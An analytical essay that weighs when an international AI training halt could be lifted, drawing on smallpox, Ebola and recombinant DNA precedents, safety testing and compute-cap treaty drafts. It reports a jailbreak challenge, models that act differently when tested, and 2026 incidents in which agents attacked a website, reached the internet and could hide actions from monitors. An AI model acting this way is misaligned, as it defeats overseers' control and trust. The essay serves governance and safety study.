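Smallpox searchers knew what they were looking for. Finke considers tracking harmful AI incidents in a similar way, and cites a database that lists 370 of them for 2025, including 211 attributed to malicious users. A fall in the number of recorded incidents could mean that AI had become safer or that fewer people had reported incidents. It may also be unclear whether the system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible for an incident, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

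The greater difficulty is that incidents under a limit on AI training are weak evidence of what would happen without it. A low number of measles cases in a vaccinated population does not mean that people can stop vaccinating. WHO could end smallpox vaccination because the virus had stopped spreading everywhere, but people could build more dangerous AI systems as soon as a training limit ended.

Deliberate tests are closer to the smallpox searches. Finke describes a test in which people had an incentive to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers to ten requests. After about 3,000 hours of work, nobody had succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The first test was useful but a poor guide to what a larger and more varied group could do. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test,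 so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

MIRI and Bostrom disagree about when the best evidence will become available. MIRI wants years of successful alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers will then be able to study the real system. A halt would postpone that work, but if the first such system escaped human control, researchers might not be able to try again.

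Scientists testing recombinant DNA could begin with a weakened laboratory bacterium. AI researchers can likewise test weaker systems first, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable ones. An internationally monitored project could raise its systems' abilities gradually and test them at each stage. Barnett and Scher ask under what conditions such a project could operate safely during a halt. A project of this kind seems the best way to reconcile the two positions, though governments would have to trust it with abilities they had denied to everyone else.

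### Choosing how long to wait

WHO based its 42-day rule on Ebola's incubation period. Finke similarly bases the notice a country should give before leaving an AI treaty on the time it takes to build a large AI data centre. The fastest builders have done this in about four months. If a country outside the treaty started building one, a member that gave four months' notice could leave in time to compete. The analogy fails because construction times, unlike Ebola's incubation period, may shorten as builders gain experience.

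A longer notice period gives more protection to the countries that stay and less to the country that wants to leave. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, would require six months' notice. MIRI's 12-month period would allow more time to check that the departing country had disabled its chips.

Bostrom prefers to let test results determine how long a pause lasts. In one of his models, a system's probability of failing each safety test equals its probability *r* of causing a catastrophe. If *r* stayed constant, the system would pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*.

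| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of passing five tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.03% |

Five passes would almost rule out the most dangerous of these systems, but they would hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. In the model, researchers also make the system safer between tests, which makes these two levels even harder to tell apart. Bostrom acknowledges this weakness, but it matters less to him because his calculations often accept risks of this size. Showing that the risk is as low as existential security requires would take a much more sensitive test, or evidence about how the system works.

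A good test is useless if nobody acts on the result. Bostrom makes this point about the companies and governments that decide when to release AI. The polio vaccine switch shows that this can happen, since GPEI went ahead without having met most of its conditions.

### Copies and falling costs

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can later find and delete every copy. Laboratories sometimes miscounted their smallpox vials, but inspectors had physical objects to look for. Barnett and Scher believe AI companies protect their technical secrets poorly, and possibly their weights too.

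MIRI's draft treaty therefore concentrates on chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. The treaty would cap the computing power anyone could keep outside monitored sites at that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gathering chips at monitored sites resembles the Nunn–Lugar programme's work with Soviet warheads.

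Under the draft, members could ask to inspect a suspected secret site, but the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The host country would then have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory unless the council excluded the suspected country from the vote. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations to check on each other.

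Counting chips would also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year as researchers find better methods. If a level takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it will take

*C*/3^*t*.

At that rate, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. Even if the treaty's limits stayed the same, a run just below the ban at 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. A run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, could match a model that the treaty bans today.

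If each of the 16 chips that anyone could keep did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to complete 10²⁴ operations. After a hundredfold improvement in methods, they could produce the same level of ability in about a week.

MIRI's proposal would slow this trend by banning research into more efficient training, a step MIRI admits is controversial and normally a bad idea. If the number of operations needed fell by a third each year instead of by two-thirds, a hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. But progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft treaty lets a technical body test new models and tighten the limits, subject to the council's veto, so the treaty could in principle keep up with such advances.

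Synthetic DNA poses a similar problem for the smallpox stocks, but for AI, costs fall much faster and start falling immediately. Even if everyone obeyed a limit, a finding that it was safe would need regular review.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have already had to decide when to end their own pauses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that this was the company's second pause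 in three months. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

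This was better evidence than going 11 days without an incident, because OpenAI had looked for failures and published some of those it found. But it said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route might still exist. The exercise also tested how well OpenAI could contain its models, not whether they would try to escape.

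OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided the result was good enough. It had an interest in resuming but, unlike WHO's smallpox unit, did not leave the judgement to outsiders. On 23 October, the company announced that it had resumed 22 days earlier.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had examined some of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year in a pilot review. They reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI's case for resuming training relied partly on those monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

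OpenAI was also still reviewing what its agents had done since the Hugging Face attack. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Its decision to resume training did not mean that it had found every consequence of the earlier failures. Resuming training was a narrower step than declaring its models safe, and the company could pause again, but it could not reverse the effects of another escape.

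Anthropic, another large AI developer, paused less of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In February it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

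Under that policy, a decision about safety depends partly on how fast other companies are moving. Countries fighting smallpox rarely had to worry that a neighbour would gain an advantage by stopping its campaign. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic can therefore argue that pausing alone would achieve little, but every company can use the same argument to wait for the others.

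### Whether the comparison helps

Supporters of an AI treaty use the precedents mainly as a source of procedures. Scher and colleagues adapt their inspection rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention and their confidentiality rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to studying the ozone problem before they agreed on cuts. But because AI is changing much faster, Finke would impose limits first and then work out the conditions for relaxing them.

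The opposing view is that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a virus. People use it for so many purposes that no single finding could cover all the dangers, and new uses will keep creating new dangers. Governments still inspect electrical wiring long after people learned to use electricity safely. If the risk from AI similarly has no end date, looking for one could encourage governments to drop protections they should keep permanently.

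Finke gives this view some support and suggests that countries could restrict particular AI abilities, such as an AI copying itself without human help or carrying out serious cyber attacks. Such rules would apply directly to the dangerous abilities and would not need an expiry date. But Finke prefers limits on computing power for now because a determined developer could cheat any existing measure of AI ability.

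The objection is sound against any claim that AI as a whole has become safe, but weaker against setting conditions for lifting a particular restriction. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, and a restriction without such conditions seems especially prone to this. Governments could instead relax restrictions in steps, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA. Barnett and Scher expect the range of permitted AI work to widen in this way during a halt.

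LessWrong's definition of the acute risk period covers every means of destroying civilisation. A government could not wait for all of them to disappear before raising a limit on AI training. It would have to judge what the next group of systems could do, who had checked the evidence, and whether it could still restore the limit after a mistake.
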